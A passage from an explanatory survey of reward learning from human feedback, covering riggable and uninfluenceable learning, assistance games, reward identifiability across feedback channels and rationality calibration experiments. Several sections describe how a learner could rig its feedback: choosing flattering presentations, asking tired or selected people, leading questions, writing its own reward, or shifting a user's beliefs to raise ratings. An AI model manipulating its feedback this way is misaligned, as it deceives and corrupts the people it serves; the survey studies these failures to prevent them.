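In the rug example, suppose the robot can choose the flattering camera angle, which adds 2 to the appeal of the route across the rug. It starts at 50% between the rug hypothesis and the hurry hypothesis, with β = 1. If its likelihood accounts for the angle, a click on the route across the rug raises the hurry hypothesis only to 57%, and a click on the other route lowers it to 15%. Clicks on the route across are much more common, so the weighted average is still 50%. If the likelihood ignores the angle, the same clicks move the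 hurry hypothesis to 73% and 27%, and the average rises to 66%. A robot that could predict the clicks, and for which fast deliveries were easier, would then have a reason to use the flattering angle.

Armstrong and colleagues' definitions imply that feedback channels differ greatly in this respect, although their paper doesn't compare them. No policy can alter a demonstration recorded before the learner's first action. The demonstration can still mislead, as the locked shortcut did, but the learner can't make the error larger. The same is true of a fixed file of comparisons. If the learner selects the pairs, however, its questions help determine the answers, and it can exploit a wrong likelihood.

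An owner's corrections depend on what the robot was about to do and whether the owner could predict it. The state of a room is good evidence of the owner's preferences only until the robot starts tidying. After that, the robot might line up the shoes itself and later mistake the neat row for evidence of the owner's taste.

Live dialogue offers the most opportunities for steering, because each answer affects the next question. Armstrong describes how a capable agent could steer people towards particular answers by asking when they are tired, choosing whom to ask, using leading questions, or exploiting words that it and the respondent understand differently. A system can also steer engagement over a longer period. A person's clicks this month may depend on what the system showed them last month, and developers have already observed systems shaping the feedback they learn from.

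A record that pools these channels can therefore contain two identical clicks that should get different weights. To weight them correctly, the learner needs to know how its own behaviour contributed to each. The likelihood can include that information, as it did the camera angle, so a common formalism can preserve it. But converting the record into a plain list of preferences loses it.

### Asking what the mother would have said

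Armstrong and colleagues introduce their remedy with the example of a reward function written in an envelope. An instruction to maximise the reward function that somebody put there an hour ago is uninfluenceable. If the agent must maximise whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the instruction is highly riggable, because the agent can write its own reward. The agent could instead maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write in the envelope, but it learns nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

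To apply this to any learning process, the designer picks a default policy π₀, and the agent works out which reward functions the original process would have returned under it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The result now depends on the environment and the default policy rather than on what the agent actually does. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had worked on related designs in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), and Armstrong and colleagues note that that paper's counterfactual reward modelling is also uninfluenceable.

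Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction in a grid of twelve squares. Money is one step north of the start and a stethoscope is one step south. The father is one step away and the mother is two, and each step reduces the reward by 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, it ends up with half of each reward function under the usual process. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. Both agents learned through Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the future reward of each action in each situation.

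| What the parents will say | What the usual agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
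| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the usual agent still makes a pointless trip to ask her, because R_B becomes certain only once she answers. When both parents are sure to say "doctor", it avoids hearing their answer because that would leave it with the less rewarding goal. In two of the four cases, the usual agent's estimate of its own reward is higher than the counterfactual agent's, but it does worse when judged by the mother's answer, so a developer who looked only at reported reward would prefer the wrong agent.

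These results show that the failures can occur in a tiny world where the agent can learn exactly how everyone will respond, but not how often they would occur elsewhere. The mother's answer is also correct only because of the default policy the designer chose. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct. The construction moves the choice of whom to ask from the agent to the designer, who must also define what counts as "asking" and "a parent". Armstrong and colleagues also concede that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. An owner who wants to keep correcting a robot would have to accept some risk of rigging or decide in advance how every correction should count.

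### A reward that never changes

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already described a setting, now called an assistance game, in which the reward is a fixed fact about the person. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ that never changes and that only the human can see. The robot infers θ from what the human does. Talking the human into saying something else doesn't change θ, so the robot gains nothing by it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists the removal of incentives for deception among the advantages of assistance games over training on human ratings.

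In the career example, θ would be the career that suits the child, and the parents' answers would be evidence about it. If the mother recommends banking to everyone, "banker" has a likelihood of 1 under both hypotheses, so her answer does not change the child's beliefs and the child has no reason to ask her.

This works only if the child knows how the mother gives advice. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot should infer from one action depends on the human's entire policy, including what the human would have done with different values. If the robot's model of that policy is wrong, it will form wrong beliefs about θ, even though θ itself is safe from interference.

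The human also has a reason to depart from the robot's model. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Making two staples would bring the most immediate reward, 1.02, but a robot that expects people to maximise immediate reward would respond with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot concludes that the human values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore gives up 0.02 of immediate reward, which the robot's model doesn't predict, and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes.

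In a simulated navigation task with 500 different reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that demonstrations chosen to teach the robot led to less regret than demonstrations chosen to maximise reward. Regret was lowest when the robot assumed an intermediate level of rationality, because a robot that expected perfection couldn't distinguish reward functions with the same best route. The teaching demonstrations departed from the robot's model of human behaviour, but they helped because the simulated human knew how the robot would interpret each move. This benefit isn't assured when the human and robot are less well matched.

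A robot that uses the same wrong model for planning and for updating its beliefs won't steer people on purpose. If that model leaves out the camera angle, the robot expects no benefit from changing the angle and misreads the clicks by accident. Deliberate steering becomes possible when the two models differ, for example when a robot learns from experience to predict clicks but keeps the designer's original rule for turning clicks into values.

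Recent work has made assistance games more practical. Earlier examples had about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* handles roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. Its abstract still lists accurate modelling of users as one of the two main difficulties. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms with performance guarantees for repeated games. These algorithms specify a policy for the human as well as the assistant, but real users will follow their own policies.

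A harder problem arises if the person's values do change. One commenter on *uninfluenceable agents* sketched the pessimistic view that people's deepest values don't exist at the start and only take shape through reflection. Another replied that these values must already be implicit in how the brain works, or nobody would have a reason to care where reflection led.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when θ can change and the machine can influence it. In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has more than two steps. A system that uses only his initial values won't convert him if he starts out sceptical,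 but will keep him a believer if he starts out as one. They compare eight objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is so cautious that in many settings the system should do nothing.

So before a designer can make the learning process uninfluenceable, someone has to decide which version of Bob has the values it should learn. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes restricting the system's policies according to the person's meta-preferences, which are their views about how their preferences may change. For instance, Bob might accept arguments but rule out manipulation. The system would still have to learn those meta-preferences from Bob, and it could influence them too.

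## What each kind of feedback could reveal with unlimited data

Suppose an owner's values never change and the robot can't influence them. Suppose also that the robot has a correct model of how the owner gives feedback and can collect unlimited feedback. Even then, it may be unable to tell some reward functions apart, and which ones depends on the kind of feedback. Skalse and colleagues prove how much ambiguity about the reward function remains under these conditions for various kinds of demonstrations and comparisons.

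### Different rewards, same data

They treat a channel as a function f that maps a reward function to all the data a person with that reward function would ever produce, such as the probability of every possible demonstration. If the true reward function is R, the learner receives f(R) and can at best find some R′ for which f(R′) = f(R). The ambiguity of the channel is the set of all such R′.

We can then rank channels without an experiment. Channel f is no more ambiguous than channel g if any two reward functions that give the same data through f also give the same data through g. A similar test shows whether a channel is good enough for a purpose. To find the best policy, for example, the learner only needs every reward function R′ that gives the same data as R to have the same best policies as R.

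Much of the ambiguity comes from potential shaping, a change that adds reward at one step and takes it back later. Give each state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Let γ = 0.9, and give the rug a potential of 5 and every other place a potential of 0. Stepping onto the rug now adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the reward. Stepping off one step later subtracts 5, which is discounted to 4.5, so the two cancel. If the robot stays on the rug forever, it loses 0.5 at each later step, which also adds up to 4.5 after discounting.

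Under the new reward function, every complete trajectory from the hall has the same total reward as before, so the owner would give the same demonstrations and the robot would take the same route. But someone who read the function would think the owner loves to see the robot step onto the rug.

If a demonstrator chooses each action by the Boltzmann rule, with a β that the learner knows, even unlimited demonstrations don't let the learner distinguish reward functions that differ only by potential shaping. The learner also can't tell how a step's reward divides among its possible outcomes, since only the average affects the choice. If two outcomes are equally likely, rewards of 10 and −10 lead to the same behaviour as 0 and 0.

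Optimal demonstrations are even more ambiguous, because they show which actions are best in the states the demonstrator visits, but not by how much. Any reward function that keeps those actions best will fit. Skalse and colleagues also have to assume that when several actions are equally good, the demonstrator sometimes takes each of them. Otherwise a reward of 0 for everything would fit any demonstration, because it makes all actions equally good.

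### Why mistakes can be informative

A person who makes mistakes can reveal more in comparisons too. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule and picks A over B with probability p, the gap in reward between the two is

r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

With a known β of 1, picking A 73% of the time implies a gap of 1, and picking it 88% of the time implies a gap of 2. A faultless chooser picks A every time in both cases, so the learner finds out which option is better (ordinal information) but not how much better (cardinal information).

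Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length determine the reward of every possible step exactly. They compare a single step with doing nothing, which has a reward of 0, and calculate the step's reward from the formula. If the person compares only complete trajectories, the comparisons leave some potential shaping undetermined. In the rug example, the extra 4.5 would show up only in a stretch of behaviour that ended on the rug.

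This advantage depends on the exact form of the noise. If someone presses the wrong button 20% of the time however large the gap in value, the learner can tell which option they prefer but not by how much. Even if larger gaps do lead to fewer mistakes, the learner needs the right curve relating the gap to the error rate. Under the Boltzmann rule, a person who picks A 99.3% of the time sees a gap five times as large as one who picks it 73% of the time. If people's errors follow a bell curve instead, the ratio is about four. Pitis's derivation of the Boltzmann rule can't settle which curve is right, because it needs at least three options.

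The learner also has to measure p. After 100 answers to the same question, an observed share of 73% still has a standard error of more than four percentage points. Someone asked the same question 100 times will also probably start to repeat their earlier answer. The learner could pool answers to similar questions instead, but it would then need to know which questions are similar.

In one fixed environment, the results are as follows.

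| Unlimited data | What remains open | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour, known β | Only the rewards of impossible steps | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, known β | Potential shaping with equal potentials for all starting states, and the rewards of steps that no trajectory can reach | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational demonstrations, known β | All potential shaping, the division of reward among a step's outcomes, and the rewards of unreachable steps | Yes |
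| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions best in the states the demonstrator visits | Yes |
| Faultless comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which of them are 0 | Not always |

Ambiguity increases from the top row down to optimal demonstrations. Faultless comparisons have no fixed place in this order. They are more ambiguous than noisy comparisons, but they can distinguish between some reward functions that demonstrations can't.

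### Five questions or unlimited questions

Larian and colleagues also compare channels with unlimited data, but they assume that people never make mistakes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. With two features, the possible weights form a disc, and each answer rules out all the weights on one side of a line. The answers together cut the disc down to a wedge, and a narrower wedge means the learner knows more about the weights.

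With five queries of one kind, demonstrations left the narrowest wedge of possibilities, because each demonstration makes many cuts, while each query of the other kinds makes one. Comparisons came next, followed by corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited queries, comparisons left the narrowest wedge, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops.

The proof of this reversal is short. A demonstration shows that the best trajectory is better than the others from the same starting point. A complete set of comparisons includes all of those results and also ranks the other trajectories against each other. Comparisons must therefore leave fewer candidates, unless the demonstrations already imply that ranking. Corrections reveal less than comparisons only because they compare trajectories with the same starting point, so the proof doesn't separate the two if every trajectory starts in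 the same place. Stops reveal the least, because a stop gives no information about features missing from the interrupted trajectory.

Larian and colleagues didn't observe the reversal at any realistic number of queries. They measured the wedges at eight query counts from 1 to 20, with 100 random samples at each. Demonstrations were ahead every time, and comparisons came close only from about 15 queries on. The experiment used one small gridworld with two features, and comparisons would probably need more queries to catch up in a task with more features.

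The choice of queries can matter more than the kind of feedback. In a gridworld, Larian and colleagues gave lava a weight of −8, squares next to lava −2, distance from the goal −1 and each step −0.05. They generated 50 layouts and held out ten for testing. When they drew the queries at random, emergency stops led to less regret than comparisons. The simulated teacher mostly stopped the robot just before it entered lava, the most heavily weighted feature, whereas two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched lava.

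They then used an algorithm that picks the layouts and questions that rule out the most possibilities. In their map of the 50 layouts, comparisons now left no regret, while stops left an average regret of 0.188. Stops also needed about 12 layouts, compared with seven or eight for comparisons and five or six for demonstrations. So a stop already answers a well-chosen question, but a learner that can choose its own questions learns more from comparisons.

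### When a perfect ranking is not enough

Larian and colleagues find that faultless comparisons reveal the most with unlimited data, while Skalse and colleagues single them out as the channel that may not even determine the best policy. This apparent disagreement comes mainly from chance.

Suppose a robot can carry a mug the long way, which is slow but safe, or take a shortcut across a wet floor. On the shortcut it has a 50% chance of arriving quickly and a 50% chance of breaking the mug. A quick delivery is worth 1 to the owner and a broken mug is worth 0. A slow delivery is worth either 0.9 or 0.1, and the robot doesn't know which. The owner ranks the three outcomes in the same order either way, so the robot can't learn which value is correct from comparisons between them, even faultless ones. But the shortcut is worth 0.5 on average, so the robot should take the long way if a slow delivery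 is worth 0.9 and the shortcut if it is worth 0.1.

A single demonstration by an optimal owner would show whether the slow delivery is worth 0.9 or 0.1, because the owner has to choose between the long way and the gamble. Enough noisy comparisons would also show this, because with β = 1 the owner would pick the quick delivery over the slow one 52% of the time if the slow one is worth 0.9 and 71% of the time if it is worth 0.1.

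In their proof, Larian and colleagues treat a demonstration as a trajectory that beats every alternative from the same starting point. That holds in a deterministic world, where the best policy always produces the best trajectory, and all their experiments were deterministic. On the wet floor, an owner can sensibly choose the shortcut and still break the mug. The demonstrated trajectory is then worse than the one the owner turned down, so comparing trajectories no longer reveals everything that demonstrations do.

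Assuming that rewards add up can partly make up for missing cardinal information. If trajectories are long enough to contain two deliveries, the owner can compare two slow deliveries with one quick delivery and one broken mug. Ignoring discounting, the slow pair is worth either 1.8 or 0.2 and the mixed pair is worth 1, so the robot can learn from the owner's answer which value is correct. How much comparisons reveal depends on which combinations the environment allows. Skalse and colleagues construct one environment in which faultless comparisons determine everything but the scale of the rewards, and another in which they determine little more than the order.

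The robot could also ask whether the owner would prefer a slow delivery or a coin toss between a quick one and a broken mug. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited faultless answers to such questions leave open only the scale of the rewards, the potential shaping that comparisons of complete trajectories always leave open, and the rewards of unreachable steps. Comparisons of gambles therefore give cardinal information even when the answers contain no noise, while comparisons of finished trajectories may not.

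### How far the channels are interchangeable

In a fixed environment, the theorems give considerable support to treating channels as interchangeable. With unlimited data and a correct model, a learner can identify the best policy from any channel in the table except faultless comparisons. A designer who wants only that policy could then choose the cheapest of these channels.

Skalse and Abate note, however, that Boltzmann-rational demonstrations determine how all policies rank, while optimal demonstrations generally determine only which ones are best. Optimal demonstrations can't show whether the second-best policy is almost as good or disastrous. Skalse and colleagues point out that the rest of the ranking matters because training often ends with a policy that isn't the best possible.

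Skalse and colleagues prove that two channels together are always less ambiguous than either alone if each can separate reward functions that the other can't. In the wet floor example, faultless comparisons show that the owner prefers a quick delivery to a broken mug, which demonstrations of a gamble don't show, and demonstrations show whether the gamble is worth taking. But most of the channels they studied are ambiguous in similar ways in a fixed environment. They expect collecting feedback in several environments to help more.

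A reward function that works in one environment can fail in another. Suppose a shortcut crosses a wet floor, and the true reward is 10 for crossing safely and −10 for slipping. If the chance of slipping is 50%, the average reward is 0. A learner that has seen only demonstrations might infer the opposite, −10 for crossing safely and 10 for slipping, because that also averages 0. If the floor then dries and the chance of slipping falls to 10%, the shortcut is really worth 8 on average, but the learned reward function assigns it −8.

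Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the probabilities of an action's outcomes change at all, a reward function that fits every demonstration from the old environment can give that action any value in the new one. The result requires rewards that can vary with the outcome of a step, so this particular ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Comparisons are less exposed to it, because a person who compares two trajectories sees whether the robot slipped.

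Larian and colleagues prove that transfer is limited even without that feature, because unlimited faultless feedback in one layout can leave open a question that another layout would answer. For example, an owner whose house has no rugs can't demonstrate how to treat them. Across 200 small random layouts, the set of reward functions that fitted every optimal demonstration ranged from a thin wedge in some to a much larger region in others.

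All this assumes that the learner's model of the person is correct. Skalse and Abate find that the standard models tolerate some errors, but that even a slightly wrong discount factor or model of how the environment responds can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Potential shaping shows how this can happen. Suppose the rug has a potential of 5,000 and the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9. Stepping onto the rug adds 4,500 to the reward, and stepping off one step later costs 5,000, which is worth 4,500 after discounting, so the two cancel. If the correct factor is 0.91, the discounted cost is 4,550, and crossing the rug carries a penalty of 50 that has nothing to do with the owner's values.

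This conflicts with a more reassuring result from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, that the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate object that this result measures the distance between reward functions by the numerical difference between their entries. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for crossing the rug are numerically close but lead to opposite routes. They also object that the result requires a single reward function that fits the data best, which most real problems don't have. The case for a common formalism is therefore weaker than the bound suggested, because a nearly correct likelihood may not be good enough.

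### Values or mistakes?

Could the learner work out the right model of the person from the same data? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't without further assumptions. They call the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour a planner. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The learner observes a policy π and looks for a planner p and a reward function R that together produce it:

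p(R) = π

In the easiest case, the learner already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would add nothing. Yet every reward function fits that behaviour when paired with some planner, a model of how the person turns rewards into actions, and three of the pairs that fit are absurd.

| Planner | Reward function | What this would mean for the owner |
|---|---|---|
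| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else | The owner wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the owner does, 0 for anything else | The owner always does the thing they like least |
| Behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The owner wants nothing |

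Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably rule out the three absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program for a sensible pair can also produce the person's policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn that policy into any of the absurd pairs, so none of them needs a much longer program than the simplest pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting the program's running time as part of its complexity doesn't solve the problem.

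They suspect that the sensible pair is much longer, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. It would need to explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is only a conjecture, but perhaps the most troubling case doesn't depend on it. Reversing both halves of the sensible pair describes a person who wants the opposite of what they really want and pursues it in the opposite way. The behaviour is identical and the program is about as long, so simplicity can't distinguish what the person wants from its opposite.

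Armstrong and Mindermann write about observed behaviour, but their argument also applies to comparisons and language, because a policy covers everything a person does, including clicking on a route and saying "Avoid the rug." In the Boltzmann rule, the reversal is a negative β. An owner who clicks on A 73% of the time may have β = 1 and value A more by 1, or have β = −1 and value B more by 1. An owner who says "Avoid the rug" may always ask for the opposite of what they want. Nobody believes this of a real owner, but that is because of what people already know about each other, not because of the click or the sentence.

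Pooling channels helps only if the designer trusts at least one of them. Suppose the owner's clicks, demonstrations and instructions all favour protecting the rug, and the learner doesn't know the sign of β for any of them. Either the owner wants to protect the rug and all three coefficients are positive, or the owner wants to ruin it and all three are negative. More data of any kind would fit both explanations. But if the designer assumes that β is positive for demonstrations, the agreement shows that it is positive for the other two. This inference requires all three channels to reflect the same reward, since otherwise the demonstrations would not be evidence about the reward behind the clicks.

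The learner might instead ask people which of their actions were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such judgements vary between cultures, and that even one person's judgements vary with the order of the questions. In one experiment on decisions under risk, participants sometimes changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. The learner would still need an assumption about how honestly and accurately people answer.

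Another approach is to learn the planner separately, for instance by giving people tasks with a known goal and recording their mistakes. This avoids the proof's conclusion by assuming that people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own goals. Skalse and Abate mention an attempt to learn the model of behaviour and the reward in two steps, which ran into considerable practical difficulties.

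Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that learning values is hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. The paper calls these normative assumptions, and a later post, *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, argues that they can pick out a reasonable reward function. Even a weak assumption can rule out some possibilities. Assuming that people usually do better by their own standards than they would by acting at random excludes the owner who always chooses the worst action. It doesn't exclude the owner who never makes a mistake, and a robot that assumed its owner was like that would help them repeat every error.

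The discussion in *Figuring out what Alice wants non human Alice* proposes extracting the assumptions that people already use to judge each other. One participant asks why this would be easier than learning people's values directly. The reply is that the assumptions, once learned, would work for anyone, whereas learning one person's values doesn't reveal anyone else's. It also describes these assumptions as part of what "human values" means. On that view, a designer who supplies them completes the definition of what the robot should learn.

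Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, but her opponent, Bob, is playing very confidently. She calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but a program that estimates the odds from the cards and calls when they are good differs internally from one that estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are bad. Looking inside can distinguish the two motives only if the variable labelled "cards" really represents the cards. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, so someone would first have to find out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

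## Experiments that give one learner several kinds of feedback

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards from Multiple Feedback Types*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) test the idea of measuring people's mistakes on tasks with a known goal, separately for each feedback channel. Earlier work had mostly left the rationality parameter β at 1 or used one fixed value for every channel, even though steering a robot can be much harder than choosing between two recordings.

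Their test world is a grid of ten by ten tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward function gives a number to each colour, and the learner considers 1,000 candidates. The candidates all have the same overall size, which fixes the unit of reward and makes values of β comparable. In the calibration phase, the person sees four reward functions, which the learner also knows, and gives five pieces of feedback that fit each one. The learner picks the β that makes these 20 pieces of feedback most probable. It then uses that β to interpret five pieces of feedback about a reward function it doesn't know.

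With simulated people who followed the Boltzmann rule, 20 answers were enough to estimate β with an average error of about 0.05 for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. Learners with a fitted β did about as well as learners that knew the true one. Learners that assumed β = 1 did much worse when people were far less reliable than β = 1 implies, but hardly any worse when people were more reliable.

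### Why too much trust costs more than too little

So far the robot in the rug example has weighed two opposite hypotheses, and each mistaken click has cancelled exactly one correct click, whatever the value of β. Now the robot also considers a third hypothesis, that the owner doesn't care which route it takes and clicks at random. The owner actually wants to protect the rug, values route A above route B by 1, and clicks with β = 1, which produces about 2.7 clicks on A for every click on B.

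A click on A can at most double the odds of the rug hypothesis against the indifference hypothesis, because the click has a probability of 50% under indifference and at most 100% under the rug hypothesis. A click on B can lower those odds by any factor.

| Assumed β | A click on A multiplies the odds by | A click on B multiplies the odds by | Clicks on A needed to make up for one on B |
|---|---|---|---|
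| 0.5 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 0.013 | 6.3 |

Overestimating β can turn ordinary noise into bias. If the robot assumes a β of 0.5 or 1, the owner's 2.7 correct clicks per mistake leave it sure that the rug matters. If it assumes a β of 5, the same ratio makes it surer with more clicks that the owner doesn't care. The outcome flips at an assumed β of about 2.2.

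Ghosal and colleagues prove the general form of the penalty. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best one by d, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−β × d), a bound that shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. Their claim that the true reward function has the highest likelihood at any assumed β when people make no mistakes is too strong, because their proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann rule. With the denominator included, a reward function that exaggerates the gap between the options can have a higher likelihood than the true one. Their simulations still support the practical advice to assume a lower β when in doubt.

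### Short-sighted people and optimists

Fitting β can also compensate for some systematic biases. Ghosal and colleagues simulated demonstrators who were short-sighted and demonstrators who gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a trajectory, and fitting β reduced regret in both cases. They scaled regret so that 0 is the best possible policy and 1 is random behaviour. When demonstrators had both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 for a learner given the exact biases.

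Fitting β did not help with optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. The β that best described a short-sighted person was nearly the same for every reward function, so a β calibrated on one set of goals also worked for another. The best β for an optimist varied with the goal, presumably because what optimists misjudge depends on what they want. No combination of reward function and β reproduced the behaviour of the strongest optimists well.

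A stable β doesn't guarantee success either. The most short-sighted demonstrators had a stable β, and the Boltzmann rule described them well, but about equally well under every candidate reward function. This is another case of partial identifiability, which calibration can't fix.

The same bias can also affect different kinds of feedback differently. Someone who is wrong about how the robot will move will plan a poor demonstration, but this error doesn't affect how they compare two completed trajectories. A robot with a model of the bias could therefore request comparisons instead.

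### When a comparison beats a demonstration

Suppose the owner wants the mug on one of eight tables, and the robot doesn't know which. Delivery to the right table is worth 1 and any other outcome is worth 0. In a demonstration, the owner could perform any of 100 trajectories, 92 of which end nowhere near a table. In a comparison, the owner sees deliveries to two of the tables and picks the better delivery.

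| β for both channels | Expected gain from a demonstration | Expected gain from a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 bits | 0.040 bits |
| 5 | 1.64 bits | 0.24 bits |

At β = 1, about 90% of the owner's demonstrations end nowhere near a table, and the robot learns nothing from them. The comparison leaves out the 92 trajectories that end this way, so every answer concerns a table, but the two tables on the screen include the right one only a quarter of the time. This weakness matters more at β = 5, because the owner usually demonstrates the right delivery without the robot having to guess which tables to ask about.

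Ghosal and colleagues found this crossover in their gridworld and explained it with a similar toy problem. Demonstrations were the most informative channel when people were reliable, and comparisons were the most informative when people were unreliable, even though β was the same for both channels. In the toy problem, comparisons were always better if the robot already knew which aspect of the reward was in doubt. Demonstrations could be better only if the reward had several aspects and the robot might ask about the wrong one.

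This undermines the common rule of starting with demonstrations and fine-tuning with comparisons. The theorem in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* still holds, but it compares two orders of feedback for a learner that will receive both kinds anyway, so it doesn't show that asking for a demonstration is better than asking for a comparison. Larian and colleagues found that demonstrations narrow down the reward fastest when queries are few, but their simulated people never made mistakes. If the demonstrator is unreliable, a learner may do better to ask for comparisons from the beginning.

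A learner that chooses its own questions uses β twice, once to pick the question and once to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues corrected β separately for each use. In the first test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons, but the learner assumed 1 for all three. Correcting the β used to pick questions mattered more in this test, because the learner had been underestimating how reliable comparisons were. In the second test, the learner assumed a β of 10, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations and 0.5 and 0.1 for the other two. The learner already asked mostly for demonstrations, the most reliable kind of feedback, so correcting the β used to interpret answers mattered more.

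### Seven people and a sliding marker

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The learner fitted β on four of the reward functions before inferring the fifth. Fitting β helped significantly with demonstrations (p = 0.02) and most clearly when the learner could choose between the two channels (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly.

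The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard. Participants moved a marker with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and if they pressed nothing, the marker kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, they had unlimited time, a drawing of each trajectory and a count of the steps spent on each colour. They also had more practice by then, because they gave all their demonstrations first. The study shows that calibration can detect a difference in reliability that the researchers built in. It isn't evidence that demonstrations are generally noisier than comparisons. Someone who guides a robot's arm without time pressure might demonstrate very reliably.

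Participants also read the reward function off the screen, so their errors were in execution. Someone choosing between two chatbot answers may hesitate because they aren't sure what they want, and a calibration task with a given goal can't measure that uncertainty. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that giving people a calibration goal may be difficult in some settings, and suggest fitting β and the unknown reward together. But as the previous section explained, the data can't separate the two without a further assumption about people.

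### Six kinds of feedback in two moulds

Metz and colleagues used more kinds of feedback and harder tasks. In six of their ten environments, a simulated body learns to run, hop or swim. In another, a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, and the other three are driving tasks. For each kind of feedback, they trained a separate reward model on 10,000 examples and then trained a policy on the model's scores. The examples were stretches of behaviour of up to 50 steps or, for descriptions, clusters of similar moments. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward or from expert policies trained on that reward.

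| Feedback | How the program produced it | What the reward model learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Sorted each stretch into one of ten bands by its true reward | A number to reproduce |
| Comparison | Picked the stretch with more true reward, leaving out near-ties | A pair |
| Demonstration | Ran an expert policy | A pair, with the demonstration better than random behaviour |
| Correction | Ran an expert policy from the same starting point and kept the result if it was better | A pair, with the correction better than the original |
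| Description | Averaged the true reward over a cluster of similar situations and actions | A number to reproduce |
| Descriptive preference | Picked the cluster with the higher average | A pair |

The conversion thus turned six kinds of feedback into two kinds of training data, and it changed demonstrations the most. A competent person's demonstration is evidence that their behaviour is better than the alternatives they had, including close ones. The converted version shows only that it is better than random behaviour. If the owner carries the mug round the rug, the comparison is with a robot that twitches at random. Carrying the mug straight across the rug is just as clearly better than twitching, so a reward function that ignores the rug can fit this comparison as well as one that protects it.

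Metz and colleagues made this choice because it worked better than pairing demonstrations with other imperfect attempts. Perhaps some of those attempts were nearly as good as the expert's over a short stretch, so labelling them as worse gave the model a misleading signal. The conversion did little harm in their tests because each policy ran in the environment that the feedback came from, where behaving roughly like the expert is enough.

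Their most surprising result was that, across all the tasks, a learned reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well a policy would do. The models trained on demonstrations and corrections correlated least with the true reward, yet demonstrations led to near-expert policies in the humanoid walking task. In a task with a four-legged body, the learned rewards correlated well with the true reward, but the policies fell short.

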